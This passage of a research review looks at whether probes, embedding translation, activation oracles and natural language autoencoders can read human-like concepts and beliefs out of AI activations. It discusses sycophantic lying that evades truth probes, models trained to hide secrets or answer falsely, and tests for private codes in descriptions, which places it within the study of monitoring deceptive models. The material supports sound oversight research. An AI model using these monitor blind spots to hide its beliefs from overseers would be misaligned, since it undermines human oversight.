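- Accuracy: on questions where the model should know the answer, the beliefs that researchers read out are mostly true.
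- Coherence: related statements get compatible values. If "the cat is in the room" gets a high probability, its denial gets a low one, and a paraphrase gets about the same one.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading beliefs works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

A representation can meet each standard to a different degree. Accuracy alone is weak evidence, because researchers can test it only on settled questions. On those questions, "true" gives the same answers as "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", much as the intended and observation-based maps agree on footage that hasn't been tampered with.

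To test whether a model uses a representation, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model stops recommending an umbrella, it was probably using that representation. This test is harder to interpret than one for grammar, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs would help a deceptive model as much as an honest one.

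These standards don't clearly exclude the observation-based map. A careful person's conclusions are accurate on settled questions, mostly coherent and available for any subject. Only the standard of use might exclude the map, but a model that had learned to please people could well use its prediction of what they would conclude.

### Who lives in Laos?

Researchers began by reading statements about very small worlds from models' activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used passages that describe beakers of colored liquid and then changes to their contents. Its probe read the activations at the point where the passage first described a beaker and chose, from a list of every possible state, the statement that best fitted the beaker's final contents.

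Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built statements from their parts instead. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", simple probes can find two names and two countries, but not who lives where. Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt had shown that the activations for each word contain a part for the word itself and a part for the pair it belongs to:

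Z(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁,  Z(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₂

The countries have matching parts of their own. If researchers exchange b₁ and b₂, the model treats Alice as living in Peru. To find the directions that hold this binding information, Feng and colleagues did the following:

1. Move the binding parts of both names to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can then only guess who lives where, so it gives the right country a probability of about 0.5.
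2. Shift the activations for "Alice" in some direction x and those for "Laos" in some direction y, and shift "Bob" and "Peru" the opposite way.
3. Ask where each person lives. The probability of the right answer rises only if x and y match as binding directions.
4. Calculate which pairs of directions have the largest joint effect, using the second derivatives of that probability.

Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to hold the binding. The full method scores how well each country, food or occupation matches each name along those dimensions, then assigns it to the name with the highest score.

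Feng and colleagues tested this on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2, with passages that each contained six facts about two people. They fitted the probes on simple template sentences, then also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. Their main score is the number of statements that appear in both the true list and the probe's list, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If a probe lists six statements and five are correct, it scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

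| Passages | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding directions with random ones, the score on template sentences fell from 0.99 to 0.33. A method that recognizes every concept but gets half the pairings wrong would also score 0.33, because only three of the nine statements that appear in at least one of the two lists would be right. The difference between the scores therefore measures what the probe gains by finding whole statements instead of concepts.

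The probe kept most of its accuracy when the model's answers became wrong, but in the hardest test, which used Spanish passages after the model had learned to answer wrongly, it got all six statements right in only 9 per cent of passages. Another test used passages that specified people's genders and gave some of them occupations that conflicted with gender stereotypes. Both the model's answers and the probe were biased toward the stereotypes, but the probe was much less biased, which suggests that some of the bias affects the binding itself.

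The method also works only with fixed lists of names and attributes, and when a passage described three people, its scores didn't clearly separate the second from the third. A more basic limitation is that it recovers what the passage states, whether or not the model treats it as true. If a passage falsely stated that a cat was in the room, even a perfect probe of this kind would recover the false statement.

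The truth of a statement can also change over the course of a longer text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied passages in which objects move between boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations for the final token didn't contain the current contents of all the boxes. A monitor that read only those activations would miss much of what the passage describes, even if the model could answer a question about any one box.

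### Objects that are not in the picture

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are closer to Christiano's camera example. They sometimes describe objects that aren't in the picture. If the activations correctly represent such an object as absent, researchers could use a probe to correct the answer. If the activations represent it as present, even the intended map would give the wrong answer, because it is meant to match the AI's own model of the scene.

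*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 photographs, each with an object covered by a black patch. When asked whether the object was there, the models correctly answered "no" for between 49 and 94 per cent of the photographs. The researchers also trained probes on the activations for the image, using unaltered photographs. On patched photographs, these probes were about 95 to 100 per cent accurate, compared with about 81 per cent for direct answers. The probes can't simply have learned that a patch means absence, because their training photographs had no patches.

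Li and colleagues blamed the network's last step, which turns the final activations into scores for words. However, a bias toward "yes" could also cause the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when an object is present and 0.6 when it is absent. It always answers "yes", so it is wrong about every absent object, but raising the threshold for "yes" to 0.75 would correct these errors. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) warns that a gap between probe and answer is not evidence of a deeper failure if a correction like this closes it. Most models in the patch experiment did lean toward "yes". One version of LLaVA, a widely studied open model, answered "yes" to 73 per cent of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only half.

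In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of models' errors occur even though the models have the necessary visual evidence. They used probes to detect both an object and an attribute such as its color. The estimated share was 84.4 per cent for LLaVA and 70.0 per cent for Qwen. After allowing for probe errors, the lower bounds were 77.5 and 61.0 per cent.

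The remedy seems to depend on the model. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of error: the evidence never arrives, the right answer appears in the middle layers but is then lost, or the model's expectations override the image. Changing the prompt to counter the model's bias reduced errors caused by expectations in Qwen and InternVL3. LLaVA improved instead when an intervention strengthened the answer in its middle layers.

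Editing an object out of an image leaves traces, and a probe may detect those traces instead of the object's absence. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed one essential part, such as a kettle's spout, from the object in each of 452 photographs. Nine models released in 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, recognized that the part was missing in 40 to 70 per cent of cases, while people did so in 98 per cent.

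In a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe separated edited from original photographs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94 from the second layer onward, compared with 0.82 for the model's immediate answers. But the probe already reached 0.87 in the first layer, and a similar probe did just as well on a region far from the missing part as on the part's own region. Luo and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the activations represented the part's absence or the editing. Adding the average difference between edited and original photographs to the activations raised the share of missing parts that the model noticed from 27.9 to 65.2 per cent, but it also raised the share of intact parts that the model called missing from 2.8 to 21.8 per cent.

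Some evidence suggests that the activations themselves can be wrong. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined a case in which LLaVA described a photograph of a skateboarder and mentioned two benches that weren't there. Their probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image positions, which the network computes before it writes any of the description. But they had trained the probe to predict which objects LLaVA would mention, not which were present, and they showed only one example. The probe may have detected that LLaVA was about to mention a bench, whether or not LLaVA represented one as real.

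Activations can still add to what a developer learns by asking the model. *CLOSE* (2026) found that invented objects were easiest to detect about halfway through the network. It also asked LLaVA how likely each object was to be real, and grouped objects with similar ratings. Within these groups, the ratings alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding information from the activations raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86.

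Mentioning an absent object isn't always a mistake, since a story based on a photograph might include a sun that is outside the frame. In *VOPE*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write such stories, then asked them whether each object they had mentioned was in the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL, 7.3 per cent of the objects it called present were absent, while 35.8 per cent of those it called absent were present. The model was therefore much less reliable when it said an object was absent. The study tested only the models' answers, so activations might still mark imagined objects more accurately.

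### A direction for truth

A separate probe for every object or attribute requires a separate set of labels. If a network had one direction for truth, researchers could give it any statement and read off whether the model treated that statement as true. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to search for such a direction without labels, using the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Their probe gives the statement a probability p⁺ and its denial a probability p⁻. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over many pairs:

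(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. For the pair "The cat is in the room" and "The cat is not in the room", the loss works out as follows:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
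| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe that labels every true statement false and every false one true also gets a perfect score, so someone must still decide which end of the direction means "true". Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2023 that there is a harder problem: features other than truth can satisfy the loss equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of what most Westerners believe. The property "a person watching the video would believe this" also fits, since a person who is sure that the cat is in the room rejects the denial. Consistency therefore can't separate the intended map from the observation-based one.

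Even with labels, a probe can fail on new kinds of statements if its training examples are too similar. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labeled statements, none of which contained a negation. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once the test included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". It fell even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

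*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) traces part of this failure to the choice of layer. Probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onward. But the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements in layers 4 to 10, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. A direction that tracks whether words belong together would behave this way, since "Paris" and "France" belong together in both a statement and its denial. The probes classified negated statements well in the middle layers. Researchers who chose a layer only by its accuracy on simple statements could therefore easily choose one where the probes fail on negated statements.

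Truth probes generalize better to new subjects than to new kinds of dishonesty. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested them on definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. Linear probes worked well across most of these domains but failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model tells people what they want to hear, and on lying in situations that reverse the usual expectations about honesty.

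Ying and colleagues also compared the directions of probes trained in different domains. The similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work in the other's domain (R² = 0.98). They removed selected directions from the activations and found that some directions for truth are general, some apply to a few domains, and some apply to only one. This is evidence against a single direction for truth, but a general direction could still be useful.

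The failure on sycophancy matters most for the hacked camera, because it occurs when a person's opinion differs from the truth. Probes did better on the models that researchers had fine-tuned to answer falsely for Bob, but in those tests a name in the prompt marked every false answer. Ying and colleagues found that post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a chat assistant, moves the direction for sycophantic lying further from the other truth directions. A developer who tests a truth probe before post-training would therefore need to test it again afterward.

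## Comparisons between models and between models and people

Probes, dictionaries and circuits provide evidence about one network at a time. Comparing networks gives indirect evidence about whether a map to human concepts is likely to exist. If separately trained networks learn similar concepts, something about the world or about learning probably favors those concepts, and people, who learn about the same world, may well have them too. This argument is weaker if the networks are similar for another reason, such as having all learned from text that people wrote.

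### How researchers score similarity

Researchers compare two networks by checking whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. They can't compare the networks neuron by neuron, because the fifth neuron in one has no particular relation to the fifth in the other.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this method to compare vision models with language models. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision models and the pictures' captions to the language models. For each picture, they listed the k pictures with the most similar activations, and for its caption, the k captions with the most similar activations. The score is the share of the listed pictures whose captions are also listed, averaged over all pictures. For example, if k is 3, a cat picture scores 2/3 when the most similar pictures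 show a kitten, a dog and a fox, and the most similar captions are those for the kitten, the dog and a sofa.

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar it was to the vision models. But the scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the models shared, on average, fewer than two of the ten neighbors on each list. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculate that unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average for k neighbors and n pictures, or about 0.01 for ten neighbors and 1,024 pictures. The models therefore share far more neighbors than they would by chance, but most of their neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

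### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis after Plato's cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows. In the analogy, pictures and text are shadows of the events that produced them. They suggest that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favors simple solutions.

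They also describe an idealized world in which the convergence is exact. Suppose a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The best solution gives them a similarity of

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If cats and sofas appear together four times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. If each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same ones, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text. Models of either kind then arrive at the same similarities.

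The hacked camera violates that assumption because two different events produce the same picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds exactly only when observations lose no information. In a preliminary test, language models were more similar to vision models when captions described the pictures in more detail.

### Correcting the scores for size

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons. Some scores compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once, and for unrelated networks these scores rise with the number of activations per layer relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A high score by chance is more likely when there are more layers to compare, because two 10-layer networks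 have 100 pairs of layers and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match their pictures, then repeat the whole search for the best pair of layers. They do this many times to find a threshold τ that scores from unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They then convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

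Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a common score for comparing the whole arrangement of inputs correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterward the correlation was 0.45, and the corrected scores showed no systematic increase with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. The models became more alike in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed those neighbors. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge only on these local relationships. Under this hypothesis, different models may all group cats together but differ in how they place cats relative to vehicles or furniture.

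### Translating embeddings without paired examples

If two models arrange their inputs in much the same way, researchers should be able to match the two arrangements without knowing which items correspond. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Search engines use them to find similar passages. The paper's method, vec2vec, took a million embeddings from each of two models, and the two sets had no text in common.

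vec2vec converts embeddings from both models into a shared form, then into either model's own form. Training imposes four requirements:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail. The same applies to the shared form, where it should be unable to tell which model an embedding came from.
- An embedding x that goes into the shared form and back to its own model should return unchanged.
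- An embedding that goes to the other model and back should also return unchanged. If F₁ translates from the first model to the second and F₂ translates back, this penalty is ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- Similarities between pairs of translated embeddings should match those in the target model.

Jha and colleagues tested the translations on new passages from the same source, in groups of 8,192. They tried every pair among five text models, and 82 to 100 per cent of translations, depending on the pair, were closer to the correct embedding than to any other in the group. Three of the models came from the same base network, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. The other pairs are better evidence, because their untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance.

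The method breaks down in several conditions:

| Condition | Correct embedding ranked first |
|---|---|
| Tweets instead of the training source | 53 to 100 per cent |
| Medical records | 1 to 100 per cent |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0 to 72 per cent |
| One pair of models, with 50,000 embeddings from the first | 81 per cent |
| The same pair, with 10,000 | 1 per cent |

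Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In one pair of models, removing either the requirement on pairwise similarities or the round trip to the other model reduced accuracy to zero.

The vec2vec method finds a map between two models without any labeled matches, which is encouraging evidence that such maps can be learned. Applying it to people would be harder, because nobody has a million embeddings from a human mind. A text embedding also represents only what a passage states, whether or not the statement is true.

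Researchers have tried similar matching between vision and language models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study that matched ten classes of pictures to their names using only the relations within each model. Accuracy reached 100 per cent when the method could try every possible assignment. A classifier built on the same idea, with no paired examples, labeled 51.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent by chance.

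### Using one network's activations in another

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, which a similarity score doesn't show. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the resulting activations a with a learned map h(a) = Wa + b, and feed the result into the later layers of another. If the combined network still performs well, the later layers can use what the early layers computed.

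Huh and colleagues review several successful attempts to connect parts of different networks. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognize objects to one trained to recognize scenes, and found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Another group connected text models without training a map between them. They described each text by its similarities to other texts, which allowed an encoder trained on English to work with a decoder trained on French. In another study, a language model answered questions about pictures using a vision model's activations, with only a single linear map between the two models.

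The approach also works outside language and photographs. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven models of how atoms interact. Researchers used a set of reference arrangements of atoms to place the representations of all seven models in one shared space, and could then isolate parts of them and stitch those parts together.

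Stitching transfers all the activations at once, so it is weak evidence about any one concept. A more specific test would transfer an intervention. If adding v to the first network's activations makes it behave as though a cat were present, then adding Wv to the second network's activations should make it behave the same way, because the stitching map h satisfies h(a + v) − h(a) = Wv. Zaghw and colleagues did something similar between small autoencoders, under favorable conditions. A successful transfer between large models would need the same control tests as causal abstraction.

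### Do two networks use the same algorithm?

Two networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to detect this without first working out what either algorithm is. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Their test works as follows:

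1. Make two variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. The variants should still carry out the original algorithm.
2. Compare one variant's activations with those of its sibling and with those of a variant of the other network. The distance depends on how accurately a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Do the same starting from the other network, and repeat this pair of comparisons n times. Count the number of times, s, that the sibling is at least as close.
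4. Calculate the score, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both networks use the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer in about half the comparisons. With 100 rounds, or 200 comparisons, it might be closer 110 times, for a score of 0.9. If it is closer 195 times, the score is 0.05, and the algorithms probably differ.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks whose algorithms they had written. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates, and each algorithm had 100 variants. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

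The next experiment used the task in which a language model must work out who receives something. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 solve this task with one circuit and Pythia models with another. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Language models of similar design can therefore perform the same task well using different algorithms.

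A high score could save a lot of work, because researchers need to interpret only a small Pythia model if a large one uses the same algorithm. But to make the variants, they still need to know which parts of each network matter for the task. The score also doesn't show how the algorithm corresponds to human concepts.

### The same picture from different internals

Sun and Toneva's language models performed the same task, but their outputs were not identical. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are effectively identical for every input. Each network receives the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its color, so running it on all the pixels draws one picture. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

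One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures without a fixed target. They saw 15 at a time and chose which ones would be parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout to reproduce the skull, starting from random weights.

In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens or closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network is not organized this way. The two halves of its picture become symmetric only in the final layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in a way that has no obvious meaning.

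Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has the same concepts as the Picbreeder network, but along different directions. They examined the main directions of variation in the activations and changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways. The identifiability theorems don't rule out this difference, because they concern only the final layer.

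The difficulty of finding the map Christiano asks about can therefore depend on how the network was trained. The trained skull network draws a mouth, but there is no convenient place inside it to read or change "mouth width". It is uncertain how far this applies to large models, because each of these networks learned a single picture, and a model that must handle many tasks benefits more from reusing concepts. Kumar and colleagues cite an example from a language model, GPT-3 (2020), which could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese.

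*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows mathematically that, for a simple type of network, separately trained models can learn representations that match perfectly. Most of the solutions with the lowest possible loss do not match one another, so something about training other than low loss must select the ones that match.

### Which picture is the odd one out?

Researchers can compare people with networks by asking which of three pictures is least like the other two, since they can't record a person's concepts as activations. They get a network's answer by finding the two pictures with the most similar activations and rejecting the third. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people reject the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models reject the cat, because they respond more to background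 color and texture.

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured such differences and then tried to reduce them by training. They collected three kinds of judgments. Coarse judgments compare broadly different things, fine judgments compare things within a category, and boundary judgments test whether one picture belongs to a different category from the other two. Random answers would be right a third of the time.

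| Judgment | Models before training (per cent) | Models after training (per cent) | Agreement among people (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Boundary | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The trained models can exceed the human figure because the correct answer is the majority's choice, and individual people often disagree with the majority.

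Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that vision models capture similarities among closely related things but not the broader organization of human concepts. Gröger and colleagues found something similar when they compared models with one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion, since most models also fell at least 8 points short of people on fine-grained judgments. Models did best at recognizing which category a picture belonged to, which many of them had been trained to do.

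The training used millions of human judgments, but these covered only a few thousand pictures, too few to retrain a large model safely. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore trained a small linear adapter on top of a fixed vision model. The adapted model agreed with 61.7 per cent of the human judgments in a test set, where the highest achievable agreement was 66.7 per cent. This "teacher" then judged a much larger set of pictures, and other models learned from its answers. Retraining also improved these models' accuracy on other tasks, including 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn categories from one example each.

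The teacher's success is more relevant to Christiano's question than the retraining is, because retraining changes the network to resemble people instead of translating the concepts it already has. A linear adapter can emphasize or combine information in the activations, but it can't add information about a picture that isn't already there. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, a study from 2022, found that a linear transformation substantially improved agreement with human judgments on pictures it wasn't fitted to. The models therefore contained much of the information needed to match those judgments, but weighted it differently.

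### Shared data and the case of AlphaZero

People took the photographs and wrote the text that these models learned from, so the models may resemble one another, and us, because of what people chose to record. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The shared structure could also come from the methods for making embeddings, how human brains process information, or conditions on Earth. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the computer scientist Alexei Efros points out that Huh's pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, unlike most of what we encounter. Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, replies that identifying what models have in common explains more than studying how they differ.

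This objection weakens the Platonic hypothesis more than it does Christiano's proposal. If a model has human concepts because it learned from human text, those concepts are still there to find. The danger is that developers might rely on this resemblance to human concepts in a system that learned from other data or has learned much that people don't know.

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Human data therefore isn't the only possible source of shared concepts. The rules of chess, however, give AlphaZero and human players the same precisely defined world and the same goal.

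In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They assumed each concept was a direction v in the activations. Among the directions that met the conditions for a concept, they looked for the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, ‖v‖₁, which favors directions that use few neurons. Because they wanted concepts that motivate a plan, they used sequences of positions, including lines of play from AlphaZero's search.

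Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI that lacked it could learn it and use it to choose better moves. It was new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former world champions. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four found the moves that fitted the concepts more often than before.

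In one puzzle, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say that many of the concepts combine familiar chess ideas in ways that conflict with traditional principles. They suggest that people learn strong expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, and that AlphaZero lacks these expectations.

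So people may be able to learn a concept that the human model lacks, and a developer could sometimes add it to that model instead of dropping it from the AI's. But four exceptional players are a small sample, and finding the right move doesn't prove that they had learned the same concept. The filter for teachability also removed any concept that another AI couldn't learn, so the result can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could understand.

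### What overall geometry leaves open

Two systems can arrange their concepts identically even if the corresponding concepts refer to different things. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are one unit apart, "ship" and "truck" are one unit apart, and every animal is five units from every vehicle. Exchanging "cat" and "dog" leaves all the distances unchanged, and so does exchanging the animals with the vehicles. A larger set of concepts usually allows fewer such exchanges, which is why vec2vec can work and why Christiano expected a rich model to have only one good match.

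An average can also hide errors about particular items. When Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from a model called GTR to one called E5, the average cosine similarity to the correct embedding (1 means the same direction) was 0.83 for ordinary passages and 0.82 for medical records. But the share of translations that were closer to the correct embedding than to any other was 84 per cent for the passages and 1 per cent for the records. The translated records were in roughly the right region, but their positions could rarely be used to identify individual records. Nearest-neighbor scores have a similar weakness. If one picture out of 1,024 has all the wrong neighbors, its own score lowers the average by at most about 0.001.

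*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures of this kind can't resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If an activation is high for cats and also for convincing fakes, it could represent "cat" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "cat or convincing fake" and always be right. The paper suggests that the hypothesis may need a more active analysis, based on how systems use their representations in tasks.

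If a hacked camera supplies a forged picture of a cat, even perfect agreement between vision models and people would not reveal the forgery, because all those who have only the picture will group it with pictures of real cats.

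## Tools that put activations into words, and their use on working systems

A probe answers one question that researchers choose in advance, and someone has to interpret the items in a dictionary. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in sentences. They call the model that writes the descriptions a verbalizer and the other model the target. A verbalizer looks more like Christiano's map than any other tool so far, since people could ask it "Is there a cat in the room?" and get an answer computed from the target's activations.

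### Activation oracles

In 2024 a method called LatentQA trained language models to answer questions about activations, but only on narrow subjects such as a chatbot's instructions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholders and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, Karvonen and colleagues take the target's activations for one token, v, rescale them to the same length as the oracle's own activations, h, and add the two:

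h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 2), rescaling makes it (0, 5), and the oracle continues its computation from (3, 9).

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about instructions that the target had received. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it was given. The third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

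Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret. The oracles had not been trained on activations from those models. The oracles named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads activations. For the hidden instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's output outperformed the oracle.

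The oracles are often wrong, and because they weren't trained to express uncertainty, they answer even when they have little information. When Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of the question moved the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction.

### Natural language autoencoders

Apart from predicting nearby tokens, an oracle's training tasks need questions with known answers, which limits them to facts that researchers can already label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the questions with a test of whether a description preserves the activations. They trained two copies of the target together. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description z of the activations h at one token. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description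 and tries to rebuild the activations. Training reduces the average squared error:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries several descriptions and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the pair by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the average squared reconstruction error and V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

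This objective doesn't require the description to make sense to a person. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations. This step alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable text.

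A readable description could still contain a private code. To check, they paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also used five tests in which they could expect the activations to contain a particular fact, such as a user's occupation. Performance improved during training for all three models, although the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input text would probably do well on all five.

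### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the target was processing, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. General statements about the text's subject were right more often than specific ones. For one text about Korean historical records, the description identified the subject correctly but named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Most of the false statements were, like this one, related to the text.

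A statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true statement also tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true.

Anyone can check a statement about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a statement like "the model suspects a trick" this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured error rates only for statements about the input.

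### The Jacobian lens

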